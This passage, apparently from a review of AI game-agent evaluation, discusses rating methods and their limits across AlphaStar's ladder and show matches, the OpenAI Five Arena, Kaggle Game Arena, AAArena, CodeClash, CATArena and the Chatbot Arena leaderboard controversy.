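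The method could produce some of this pattern by itself. Neighbouring bands are almost equally strong, so a few lucky games can decide which one "beats" the other, and if coin tosses decided every result, a quarter of all trios would form cycles. At the ends of the scale, where there are fewer players, more results are likely to come from the Elo formula, and three bands whose results all come from it can't form a cycle. Cycles might therefore be most common where there is the most data, even if chess were equally cyclic at every level.

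Averaging everyone in a band also hides the cycles that players notice, such as an aggressive opening that works against one style and fails against another. The study is good evidence that results between rating bands don't follow a perfect order, but it doesn't measure how often three individual players beat each other in a circle. *JiangJun* (2023) applies the same two measures to human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) and also finds cycles.

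### AlphaStar on Battle.net

In the best-known test of an AI agent on a human ladder, Vinyals and colleagues entered three versions of AlphaStar on Battle.net in 2019, each playing all three StarCraft races. The first had trained only by imitating human games, and the other two had also trained in the league for 27 and 44 days.

| Version | Games per race | Protoss rating | Terran rating | Zerg rating | Ranked players below it |
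|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 | 84% |
| 27 days in the league | 60 | – | – | – | 99.5% |
| 44 days in the league | 30 | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 | 99.8% |

The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with every race. The researchers limited how fast it could act and made it use a camera view like a human player's. Battle.net chose its opponents and maps. Its opponents, like most players, had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they didn't know which of their games were against it.

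The 99.8% is a share of the about 90,000 people on the European server who had played enough in recent months to be placed in a league, so about 180 of them were rated higher. The percentage would be different on another server, or if Blizzard also counted people who had stopped playing.

The four-digit ratings are imprecise. In 30 games against equally strong opponents, luck typically moves a win rate by about 9 percentage points. Under Battle.net's formula, that is about 130 rating points, so a 95% margin of error is roughly 250 points either way. The 227-point gap between AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran ratings could easily be due to luck. The finding that AlphaStar was far above most players is much more certain, because it was rated more than 2,000 points above the imitation-only version, which was itself rated above 84% of players.

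The mix of opponents mattered too. AlphaStar's Protoss agent won all of its few games against Terran players. Its rating would probably have been higher if it had faced more Terran players, and lower if it had faced more players of a race it beat less often.

Vinyals and colleagues checked whether AlphaStar's win rate fell as expected against higher-rated opponents, and found that it closely followed Battle.net's model. This supports using a rating to summarize AlphaStar's results against the players it met. But the check, like the one in *SOCIALGYM*, sorts opponents by strength, so it could miss differences between playing styles.

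AlphaStar's anonymity was hard to maintain. Players identified the 27-day version after 50 games, and the researchers stopped that test while its rating was still rising, so its true level may have been higher. They spread the final version's games over several accounts to create stable conditions for estimating its strength, and they state that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

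This test could miss a strategy that always beats AlphaStar. If 2% of ladder opponents used one, there would be a 55% chance of meeting none of them in 30 games. Meeting one would add a single loss, which would barely affect the rating. But an opponent who knew the strategy and could play AlphaStar whenever they wanted would win every game. The cannon rushes that Huang and colleagues noticed in AlphaStar's published games suggest that this danger is real.

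### The show matches

In AlphaStar's earlier matches against professionals, its opponents had different information. In December 2018, a preliminary version played five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind published the results in January 2019. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. This version also didn't have to move a camera to see visible units across the map.

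TLO and MaNa knew they were playing an AI, but they couldn't practise against any one agent because DeepMind used a different agent from the league in every game, as Irpan explains in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*. A weakness that a player found in game two might have been absent from the agent in game three. Irpan mentions that several friends wanted to see a professional play one agent many times, which would have tested whether the professional could learn to exploit it.

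MaNa then won an exhibition game against a new prototype that had to control a camera and had trained for only seven days. According to Irpan, the prototype struggled with drops, in which transport ships unload troops behind an opponent's army. In response, it kept marching its army back and forth across the map. DeepMind's camera-based agents had ratings above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, higher than its estimate for MaNa.

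One game can't show that the internal rating was wrong, since the weaker player sometimes wins. The loss could also have come from the prototype's shorter training, its more restricted view, or MaNa's experience of five earlier games against related agents. The ten wins are strong evidence that AlphaStar could beat professionals who hadn't prepared for it, on that map and with that interface, but much weaker evidence that it could beat a professional who was able to study one agent.

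### OpenAI Five's public Arena

OpenAI had already seen an agent beat professionals and then lose to the public. Dota 2 is normally played by two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base, but it also has a one-on-one version. In August 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one bot beat several top players, including Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), visitors to that month's Dota championship played the bot more than 1,000 times, trying anything they could think of, and some of them beat it.

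Players beat the bot with three kinds of trick. In the first, the player got the bot's "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that both sides send out, to chase them around the map until the bot's tower fell. In the second, the player used two cheap items to outrun the bot early in the game. The third required accurate early attacks, and several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

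OpenAI Five, the later five-player agent, learned by playing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OG may not have been the strongest available opponent, since one ranking of professional teams had them eleventh at the time (Irpan, 2019). N0tail, an OG player, thought his team would win at least one of five further games and would be winning "very very reliably" by the time they had played 50.

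OpenAI then opened the agent to the public from April 18 to 21, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether anyone could exploit the agent or beat it reliably. Any team could sign up and play as often as it liked. The agent didn't learn during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes.

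Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. OpenAI's wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without those games, the agent's record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. People often quit because they were losing, so excluding the abandoned games would underrate the agent, but those games give little evidence of how it would have performed in a full game.

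This 99.4% isn't comparable with AlphaStar's 99.8%, because it is the share of games OpenAI Five won, while AlphaStar's figure is the share of players rated below it. If all of OpenAI Five's opponents had been equally strong, a 99.4% win rate would put it about 890 Elo points above them. But the players volunteered, and OpenAI had no private data on their ratings, so this gap can't be converted into a place on the Dota ladder.

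Most teams that beat OpenAI Five did so only once or twice, but one won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the human wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). If every team had a 0.6% chance in every game, ten wins in a row would be practically impossible. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes what this team did:

- Its players attacked different parts of the map separately and avoided large team fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at.
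- They stopped the agent's creeps from reaching their base. Buildings in Dota take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so this made the base hard to destroy.
- They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the agent's main building before it reacted.

The average result against all teams therefore did not show a weakness that one team could take advantage of repeatedly. OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued that nobody had found an exploit as easy as those that beat hand-programmed bots. The evidence partly supports this. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. The first human win also took 459 games.

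However, four days gave players little time to search for weaknesses. They shared advice on Reddit and Discord, so later teams could build on what earlier ones had discovered, but the Arena closed before many of them could practise the ten-win team's approach. The 7,257 games are a good test of how OpenAI Five handled a large and varied group of strangers, though they can't rule out an exploit that more players could have learned in another week.

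### Anonymity, repetition and choice of opponent

The tests of the two agents gave human players very different opportunities.

| Test | Who the opponents were | Did they know they faced an AI? | Could they keep playing the same agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Two professionals | Yes | No | Won 10 of 10 |
| AlphaStar camera prototype | MaNa | Yes | No, one game | Lost |
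| AlphaStar final version, Battle.net | Players with similar ratings | No | Not knowingly | Ratings of 5,835 to 6,275 |
| OpenAI Five against OG | World champions | Yes | Two games | Won 2 of 2 |
| OpenAI Five Arena | Anyone who signed up | Yes | Yes | Won 7,215 of 7,257 |

Anonymity makes a ladder rating easier to interpret, because opponents play roughly as they would against another person. It also prevents them from using what they know about AI agents. As nadipity pointed out, that knowledge can be an advantage, and so can people's ability to learn from one game to the next. But part of a professional's rating comes from skills that may not work against a program. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said he had realized how much of his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

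Repetition can let an opponent turn a lucky discovery into a plan. The Arena results are consistent with this but don't prove it. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies they played about six games each. The other teams averaged about two. The winners may have learned from playing more, or they may have been better teams that enjoyed the challenge and stayed longer. Playing more games also gave them more chances to win by luck. Because the group includes only teams that won at least once, the 24% overstates how often they would win new games.

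The choice of opponents determines which weaknesses can appear. Matchmaking paired AlphaStar with strong all-round players, while OpenAI Five's Arena admitted anyone, including specialists in unusual tactics. But the games, the agents' training and the rules also differed. For example, OpenAI Five used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) collects criticisms of earlier OpenAI matches, including that the agents coordinated abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. A higher win rate in one test could come from better strategy, quicker reactions or a restricted game that suited the agent.

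Researchers could separate some of these effects by freezing one agent and randomly assigning players of similar strength to two groups. Both groups would play the agent 50 times, but only one would know that every game was against the same program. If that group's win rate rose faster, the difference would measure how much people gain from knowing that their opponent stays the same. A third group could face a different agent of equal strength in each game, which would show how much of the improvement came from learning one agent's habits rather than from general practice.

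## Public leaderboards for AI agents

Most public leaderboards for AI agents use programs rather than people as opponents, so the operators control who plays whom, how often, and how long each opponent stays. New language models keep joining the opponent pool in Kaggle's Game Arena, while every agent in AAArena faces the same fixed archive of human-written programs.

### How Game Arena pairs its models

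*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) describes the platform's first version, in which every pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker. This was affordable with about ten models. But by November 2026 the platform had 39 models, which form 741 pairs, and 100 hands of poker between two of them cost about $35.

The platform now plays fewer matches between models whose order is already clear, a match being one complete contest such as a chess game or a session of 100 poker hands. As Plomecka and colleagues explain, a scheduler runs about every four minutes in each game. It fits Bradley–Terry ratings to that game's results and estimates q, its confidence that the higher-rated model in a pair really is the stronger one. The full target for a pair is T matches with each model moving first, and T is 20 in most games. The scheduler keeps this target while q is at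 most 95%. Above that, it lowers the target to:

T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

In poker, where T is 100, the target drops to 78 matches at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%. A new model has no results yet, so all its pairs start with the full target.

Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 96% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. Game Arena played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, which cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Plomecka and colleagues also replayed an earlier chess tournament under the rule. In that tournament, each pair of the 18 models had played 40 times. The scheduler needed 1,462 of the 6,120 matches on average and found the same top five in all 200 replays.

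The saving can also shift the ratings. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the schedule when the rating gaps between pairs of models don't add up, and a single rating can't match a model's strength at ten different games. Plomecka and colleagues ran a simulation in which they removed each model and re-entered it as a newcomer. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, and chance accounted for at most 2.5 points of this. The rest came from the schedule. In very lopsided pairings, the simulated scheduler almost always stopped after two matches, while the real one had played about seven on average. The simulated newcomers therefore played a larger share of their matches against close rivals, which pulled their ratings towards the middle. A difference of this size matters because the leading model is only 63 points ahead of the next one.

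### One rating from ten games

Game Arena's combined leaderboard fits one set of Bradley–Terry ratings to matches from ten games. It weights each match in game g by 1/N_g, where N_g is the number of matches played in that game. Each game therefore has the same total influence, and one chess match counts as much as 3.4 poker matches. In an unweighted fit, poker would have twice the influence of an average game because it supplies a fifth of all matches.

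Giving every game equal influence is still a choice, and it affects how models compare. When the leaderboard had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings of 247 and 243. In their direct matches, Opus won 54 of 68 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, while Sol won all eight at chess and 118 of 200 at poker. Adding a few more games like checkers would probably put Opus clearly ahead. The top of the current leaderboard is less sensitive to the choice of games, since the same four models stay in the top four when any one game is left out.

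Successive leaderboards also need a shared zero point. Within a single leaderboard, Game Arena can set the weakest model's rating to zero. Repeating this for each new leaderboard would shift every rating whenever a weaker model entered or the weakest one improved. Game Arena therefore adjusts each new fit so that 15 models from the 23-model leaderboard keep their original average rating of 165.49. These models are a reasonable anchor because neither they nor the software they play through has changed since then. Their individual ratings can still move, because the adjustment fixes only the average.

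### From 23 models to 39

The 23-model leaderboard used 64,251 matches. By 11 November 2026, 16 more models had entered and the leaderboard used 147,015 matches in total. The new models took the top four places, and GPT-5.5 dropped from first to fifth.

The 15 unchanged models stayed in nearly the same order. No model moved more than one place within the group, and 103 of the 105 pairs kept their order. This gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.96. The ratings changed more, as in these six models.

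| Model | Rating among 23 models | Rating among 39 models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 310.6 | 283.6 | −27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 247.0 | 248.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 243.3 | 221.8 | −21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 231.5 | 227.5 | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 164.1 | 176.8 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2 | 81.4 | +19.2 |

GPT-5.5 lost 27 points although the model itself hadn't changed. The 95% intervals around its two ratings don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It would have looked like 105 points if the weakest model had stayed the zero point. Strong models in the group of 15 tended to lose points and weak ones to gain them, and GPT-5.5's predicted chance of beating GPT-5.4 mini therefore fell from 81% to 76%. Nearly all the earlier matches among these models are still in the data, so most of the change presumably comes from matches against other models and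 from the new mixture of close and lopsided pairings.

The stable order is good evidence that these 16 newcomers didn't reorder the models already there. However, the new ranking reuses 28,573 of the 30,654 matches among the 15 models, so it isn't an independent repeat of the first. The newcomers also resembled the existing entrants. All are language models from the same four companies, and none entered as an exploiter trained to beat a particular rival. So this check, like the one in *SOCIALGYM*, provides little evidence about how the models would do against a different kind of opponent. Plomecka and colleagues caution that every rating they report is "conditional on the model pool", as well as on the choice of games, the rules for filtering matches and the matches actually played.

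The other eight original models received a better harness, the software that describes the position to a model and reads its reply. Game Arena treats each upgraded model as a new submission. With these eight included, tau falls to 0.73 and the largest shift rises to eight places. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.6 to 146.9 points. The new harness therefore moved these models much further than 16 new opponents moved the others.

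Kaggle also stopped scheduling matches for six older models in early October 2026, as newer ones arrived. Their past matches still count toward the ratings and they keep their places in the table, but they no longer play new models. Gemini 4 Carbon, the current leader, has never played o3, one of the six. Their ratings imply that Gemini 4 Carbon would win 82% of the time, a prediction based entirely on their results against other models. Because Kaggle keeps the old matches, retiring a model doesn't immediately change the other models' ratings. But as newer models replace the active ones, fewer active models will have played the retired ones, and nobody will be able to check predictions like this one.

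### AAArena's frozen archive

AAArena avoids these shifts by keeping its opponents and their ratings fixed. An AI agent writes a program for one of the 12 games, and the program then plays all the human-written programs for that game. Yang, Liu and colleagues find its rating r by solving:

Σ P(r beats r_j) + P(r beats r̄) = S + ½

The sum runs over all the program's matches, r_j is the opponent's fixed rating in match j, and S is the program's total score, with a draw counting as half a win. The other two terms add an imaginary draw against an opponent with the archive's average rating r̄, which keeps the rating finite for a program that wins every match.

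Every AI-written program faces the same opponents, so a higher total score always produces a higher rating. The rating ranks AI agents exactly as their average win rate would, and one agent's result can't affect another's. To take first place, an agent needs a higher rating than every human program, but it doesn't have to beat the top human program in their direct matches.

The archive's 1,920 programs include several related versions from some contestants. Exact copies would not affect the clone-invariant ratings described earlier, but this rating counts every version separately. A program that happens to counter one contestant's approach can therefore collect several wins against that contestant's versions.

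Yang, Liu and colleagues published results for seven combinations of model and coding software in October 2026. They ran each combination three times per game and reported the median. Claude Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, came first in six games. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3, both in OpenAI's Codex, came first in four each. No combination came first in the other six games, although three combinations came second in Dorado, a game of mining and combat. Only Opus 5.5 used Claude Code, so its lead could come partly from the coding software.

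All seven combinations came first in Rollman, a maze chase. Their ratings there range from 534 to 1,010, but runs stop as soon as they reach first place, so these numbers don't show how good each agent could have become. The archive is no longer a useful test of the best agents in this game, which is the main risk of a frozen pool. Other games still leave plenty of room for improvement. When given three times as many practice matches and evaluations in four games where it had done badly, GLM-5.3 improved in two of them but came first in none.

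Only the best of an agent's 16 evaluations counts, so a risky change that fails uses up one evaluation but doesn't lower the agent's score. In Dorado, GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st to second even though two of its experiments fell to 43rd and 46th. But the agent makes its revisions using results against the same archive used to score it, and Yang, Liu and colleagues say their results "do not measure generalization to unseen opponents".

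### Choosing practice opponents

AAArena's agents normally decide for themselves which archived programs to practise against. To find out how much this matters, Yang, Liu and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on three games with four ways of choosing:

- The agent picked its own opponents.
- It started with the program ranked 30th and could only move on to stronger ones.
- It met programs drawn at random.
- It met only the four highest-ranked programs.

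Practising against only the top four opponents gave the lowest rating in all three games. Facing progressively stronger opponents worked best in Pacman and AntWar, while letting the agent choose its opponents worked best in Miracle. Letting the agent choose also worked better than picking opponents at random in all three games. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less from repeated mismatches. AlphaStar's designers reasoned similarly when they gave struggling agents opponents of about their own level.

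The smaller differences are less reliable. In Pacman, an agent that chose its own opponents was rated 2,097 and came fourth, but in a separate experiment with apparently identical settings, it was rated 2,704 and came first. That 607-point gap is about 20 times the 31-point advantage of moving up step by step. The poor result for the top four is more convincing because it appeared in all three games.

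### CodeClash and its ladder

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) also has language models write game programs, but against other models doing the same. A tournament between two models has 15 rounds. In each round, both models edit their programs, the programs play each other, and both models receive the logs but not the opponent's code. Each program always plays the rival's latest version. This is a demanding form of latest-opponent pool, because the rival may edit its program again before the next round, and preparing for the version in the logs may then not help.

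Each pair of the eight models played ten tournaments in each of six games, for a total of 1,680. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Elo rating, 1,389, followed by GPT-5 with 1,360 and o3 with 1,343. The order varied between games. In poker, Sonnet 4.5 ranked fourth, behind GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues also built CC:Ladder, a test with a fixed set of human-written programs as opponents, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. They ranked the programs by playing them all against each other. A model starts with the weakest program's code and faces the others in order of strength. It moves up if it wins enough of seven rounds, including the last, and keeps its improved code for the next opponent. Its score is the rank of the strongest program it beats in the best of five runs. The table compares the four models with ladder scores in the paper, and higher numbers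 are better in every column.

| Model | RobotRumble: Elo against models | RobotRumble: ladder score (of 58) | Core War: Elo against models | Core War: ladder score (of 264) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,423 | 43 | 1,641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1,293 | 51 | 1,199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,044 | 54 | 1,043 | 233 |

The ladder rankings of these four models are closer to the reverse of their order on the main leaderboard, although the paper calls the two "broadly consistent". GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models, yet it climbed highest on both ladders. Sonnet 4.5 had the best rating in both games but came last on one ladder and third on the other. The Spearman correlation between rating and ladder score is −0.8 in each game. Four models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but they do show that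 ratings against other models can be a poor predictor of results against human-written programs, much as Alpha-Kitten's playoff failed to predict results against outsiders.

The mismatch more likely comes from differences in what the two tests reward than from lucky runs. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues repeated the climb with different coding software for three of the models, no score changed by more than two ranks. In the tournaments, a model can make up for losing to one rival by beating the others. On the ladder, the climb ends at the first program the model can't beat, even if it could have beaten every program above that one. In a game with cycles, a mediocre program with the right style can therefore block a strong one. Ladder opponents also never change, so a model doesn't need to anticipate a rival's next revision.

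None of the models tested, all from 2025, finished either ladder. Opus 5.5's first places on AAArena suggest that newer models have caught up with human programmers in at least some games.

### CATArena's past versions

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a historical pool. Its agents write programs that play each other at Gomoku, Texas hold'em, chess and bridge. Before the next round, each agent receives the match logs, the standings and all its rivals' code.

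Win rates among current programs can't show whether the whole group is improving. In a two-player game where draws count as half a win, the group's average win rate is always 50%, however good the programs become. CATArena uses current rivals only for an agent's starting score. To measure improvement, it scores each version of an agent's program against every other version that any agent produced in any round. With six agents and four rounds, each version has 23 opponents, including any written later. The improvement score is the slope of a line fitted to the agent's results over the four rounds.

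Fu and colleagues found only a weak link between starting well and improving. In chess, Claude started with a 90% win rate and then lost about 6 percentage points per round. In Gomoku, Gemini started at 25% and gained almost 16 points per round. An agent that starts at 90% has little room to rise, which explains part of the contrast. Fu and colleagues also ran the four-round sequence only once for each group of agents, so one bad revision could considerably change an agent's measured rate of improvement.

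Sharing code also changes the pool. In hold'em and bridge, the agents' results became more alike from round to round, and in hold'em two agents abandoned their own strategies to imitate a rival's. Once several agents have copied a program, the historical pool contains near-clones of it, and an agent that learns to beat the original gets credit for beating each copy. A rising score may then partly reflect success against the most copied strategy.

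### Chatbot Arena and the Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a widely followed leaderboard, ranks language models by human preference. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The models never interact, so neither can exploit the other's weaknesses. But the ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes, and the operators still decide which models appear, how often and for how long.

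*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined these decisions using about two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found that models appeared on Chatbot Arena at very different rates. The highest daily rate for a model from OpenAI or Google was 34%, about ten times the highest rate for one from the Allen Institute for AI. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, unequal rates would only make the ratings of rarely shown models less precise. However, each appearance also gives the developer data about what users ask and prefer. To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win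 rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Some companies could also test private variants and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because the winner had the luckiest votes. If each rating has a typical error of 5 points, the highest of 27 ratings for identical variants will be about 10 points too high on average. If the variants differ, the company also learns which one the Arena's voters prefer.

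The leaderboard's operators dispute how large this effect is. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, arguing that the numbers behind it are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the study's simulation draws scores from a bell curve instead of fitting Bradley–Terry ratings, so its result depends on the assumed spread. The note's own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences. The note's objection to the 100-point figure is fair, but its simulation doesn't cover variants that differ, and developers have little reason to submit identical ones.

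LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of models without disclosing the ones it doesn't release. New votes after the release would correct for lucky scores, but not for the advantage of having picked the variant that voters like best. AAArena also counts the best of several attempts, but it gives every agent the same number of attempts.

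Another disagreement was mostly about whether "open" includes models that publish only their weights. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The study's current version attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that publish only their weights. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from the comparisons without notice, although the official list of retired models had only 47. They argue that such removals can violate the assumptions behind a Bradley–Terry rating. For example, if users start asking harder programming questions after a model is removed, its rating is based on easier prompts than the ratings of newer models. The Decoder reports that the operators were reviewing some of the study's recommendations, including fairer ways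 of choosing which models to show. Since September 2025, LMArena has kept a public log of changes to its rating method.
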